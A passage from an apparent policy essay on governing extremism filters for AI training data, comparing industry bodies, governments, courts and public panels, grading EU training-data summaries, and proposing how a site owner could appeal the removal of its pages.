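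This arrangement limits the damage from one company's mistake, provided the others review their matches. The labels are easy to misapply. In July 2021, 77.2 per cent of the database was labelled as glorifying terrorist acts, and 0.1 per cent as imminent and credible threats. Most entries therefore depended on somebody's judgement about praise, one of the matters on which national laws differ most. Outsiders can't check those judgements from the fingerprints, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into a picture.

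Member companies govern GIFCT, with advice from a committee of governments, academics and civil society groups. Its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, had run the US National Counterterrorism Center. GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, which reported a widespread view among the people it consulted that the database focused too heavily on Islamist material. Within weeks, GIFCT decided to add attackers' manifestos. Outside criticism had some effect, then, but people whose videos are in the database have no vote and must complain to whichever platform removed the videos.

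If AI developers shared a filter in the same way, they would be unlikely to review millions of matching documents by hand. One company's error could then spread to all their models, and users would no longer be able to turn to one model for information missing from another.

### Governments and courts

Governments have the most formal procedures for appeal, but these are for the groups on their lists. The American statute lets a listed group go to court, but it gives no right of appeal to a historian whose archive a developer removed from its training data because it contained the group's communiqué. Even if the group wins, models trained in the meantime do not change.

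Courts publish their reasons and can overrule a minister, but they have to wait for somebody to sue. The owner of an excluded website would struggle to find a legal claim, because nobody has a right to be included in a company's training data. Users who get worse answers as a result would struggle even more, since they would first have to show that something was missing from the data. No court is known to have ordered a developer to restore a text it had filtered out.

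The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a right to reasons and a way to complain when a platform removes their posts. But it protects the users of a service, and a blogger doesn't become a user of the developer's service when a crawler copies their pages. Even for Claude users, Anthropic considers only some features of Claude.ai to be covered by the act.

### Asking the public

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes Anthropic's experiment, in which about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online discussion platform, to propose rules and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a "constitution" and used it in post-training. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic, and did equally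 well on tests of language and mathematics.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

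Both experiments were about how a finished model should answer, not about pretraining data or its filters, and the company kept the final decision. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps might not seem legitimate.

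A panel could still help with a filter if it judged real documents, such as the four about the Harbour Front, instead of voting on a general principle. Three difficulties would remain:

- The 80 per cent agreement is an average over many subjects, and political speech was among the worst. Extremism would probably divide people more.
- Opinions move. OpenAI had earlier funded ten teams to try out ways of consulting the public, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, an event notice. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams saw opinion change often, even from one day to the next. A company can revise a chatbot's rules when that happens, but a pretraining filter affects a model for as long as people use it.
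- A majority can be hostile to a small movement. If most people in Corvia dislike the River Assembly's campaign for a referendum, a panel of Corvians might vote to remove its website just as readily as their government would.

The table puts the same five questions to each possible decider.

| Decider | Who appoints it? | Does it publish its definition? | Whom does it tell about a removal or listing? | Who can challenge it? | Can it correct a trained model? |
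|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's staff | Managers | None of the eight developers compared earlier does | Nobody | Nobody has a right to | Yes |
| Government (US terrorist list) | President, with the Senate's consent | Yes, with the names | Congress first, then the public | The listed group, in court | No |
| Industry body (GIFCT) | Member companies | The labels, but not the content | Other members | Members | No |
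| Independent board (Oversight Board) | Meta at first; now the Board and its trustees | Its decisions, but not Meta's list | The user in each case | Users can appeal to it; Meta can reject its policy advice | It can only recommend this |
| Court | Depends on the country | Yes, in laws and judgments | The parties | The parties, on appeal | Perhaps by order, but none is known to have done so |
| Public panel | The company or its researchers | Usually | Nobody | Nobody | No |

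Only the company can change its model, so anyone else who makes the decisions must rely on the company to carry them out. Yet the company currently gives outsiders the least information and the fewest ways to object.

### What outsiders can learn today

The main public source of information about a model's filter is the summary of training data that the EU requires. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to post a summary of the datasets used to develop their models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares what policymakers want from such laws to nutrition labels.

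The number of EU summaries has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four in January 2026, plus a similar document for a Microsoft model. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three researchers work, counted 39 by 7 August, five days after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rule. By early December the lab had found 80 and graded 64 of them. It believed that another 46 models still lacked a required summary, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

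The grades, from A+ down to F, measure how clear and complete a summary is ("transparency") and whether people can find it, understand it and act on it ("usefulness"). These are some of the grades on AIAL's tracker:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
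| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 3B | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Small and open developers do best. The lab gave 27 of the 64 summaries a D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one it had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Readers can learn little about extremism from even a good grade. Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on 242 points, and only 17 of them concern the part of the form that covers illegal content and copyright opt-outs. Apertus 1.5 has an A+ for usefulness although its developers don't define extremism. The form also lets companies leave out trade secrets when they describe how they remove illegal content.

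EU enforcement has begun, but on subjects other than extremism. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked leading developers about security and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright. Some of the developers it contacted had published no summary of their training data. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, though no fine over a summary is known so far.

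The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. Any person or organisation can use it, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A campaign group could complain that a developer's summary was missing or too vague, but a complaint that the filter had removed the group's website would fail because the AI Act doesn't regulate which websites a developer filters out.

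### Would a published filter be easier to evade?

Facebook argued that extremists would study its list and work around it if it were public. AI developers could make the same argument for keeping their filters secret, and the danger is real. The network of pro-Russian websites that TildeOpen's developers cited shows that propagandists can publish large amounts of text online that crawlers will copy. If they knew which words a filter looked for, they could avoid those words.

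How much publishing a filter's definition would help extremists evade it depends on what the developer publishes. A keyword list is easy to evade by misspelling a name, but a definition based on conduct is much harder to get around. If a group learns that a filter removes calls for violence, it can get its text through by leaving them out, but the developer will then have kept out what it wanted to. The group could switch to hints and code words, but extremists already do that on forums without having seen any AI company's filter.

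Timing also separates a training filter from Facebook's list. Facebook applied its list to new posts every day, so publishing it could have helped people evade it immediately. A developer can publish its filter after freezing the training data, when nobody can add more text to that model's data. Writers could still use the published filter to prepare for the next model, so the developer would have to revise the filter's weaker parts each time.

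Publishing the names of removed websites would give readers a directory of extremist sites. A developer could instead let people look up one address at a time. Determined users could still test thousands of addresses, but they would already know most of the ones they tried.

Secrecy can also keep outsiders from finding a filter's errors. Had Google's list of "bad" words not been public, Dodge and colleagues could not have shown that it removed African American English at a high rate. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the definition, the exemptions and the error rates, and to show the keywords and the classifier only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. Extremists would learn little from the published material that they can't already learn from government lists and platforms' own rules.

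### An appeal for a missing website

Suppose the River Assembly suspects that a developer has removed its website from a model's training data. It can search its server logs for visits by the developer's crawler, check whether Common Crawl holds copies of its pages, and ask the model about the referendum. A poor answer could mean that the crawler never visited, that a quality filter rejected the pages, that an extremism filter removed them, or that the model trained on them but learned little.

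The EU's form doesn't resolve this. For large companies, its list of crawled domains covers only the top 10 per cent by amount of content, and a small campaign's site would almost never be among them. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the specific sites it crawled. The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. This recommendation is mainly meant to help copyright holders, and if a provider answered "no", the River Assembly still wouldn't know why.

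A developer could close this gap by recording which filter removed each document and letting site owners look up their own domains. That would not help people who posted on message boards they do not own, and much of the extremist text in Dolma came from such boards.

The number of appeals should be manageable. A filter that removed one document in 2,000 from a collection the size of Dolma would remove about 2.5 million. If one removal in 1,000 led to an appeal, the developer would receive 2,500. At 20 minutes each, one reviewer could finish in about 21 weeks, although the work would need several people who together knew the relevant languages and politics.

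If the River Assembly won, the developer would have to correct both the model and the filter. It could train the current model further on the restored pages, or let it look them up when asked about the referendum, and then include them in the next model's training data. It would also have to remove the mistake from the examples used to train its classifier, as the Oversight Board told Facebook to do after the Öcalan case. Otherwise the next filter might remove the pages again.

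One successful appeal should also prompt a search for similar errors, since most people affected will never complain. In the Öcalan case, one user's appeal exposed a three-year-old error. A developer that kept the removed documents could rerun the corrected filter on all of them and restore other peaceful campaigns' documents along with the River Assembly's. This would not correct the answers the old model had already given people about the referendum.
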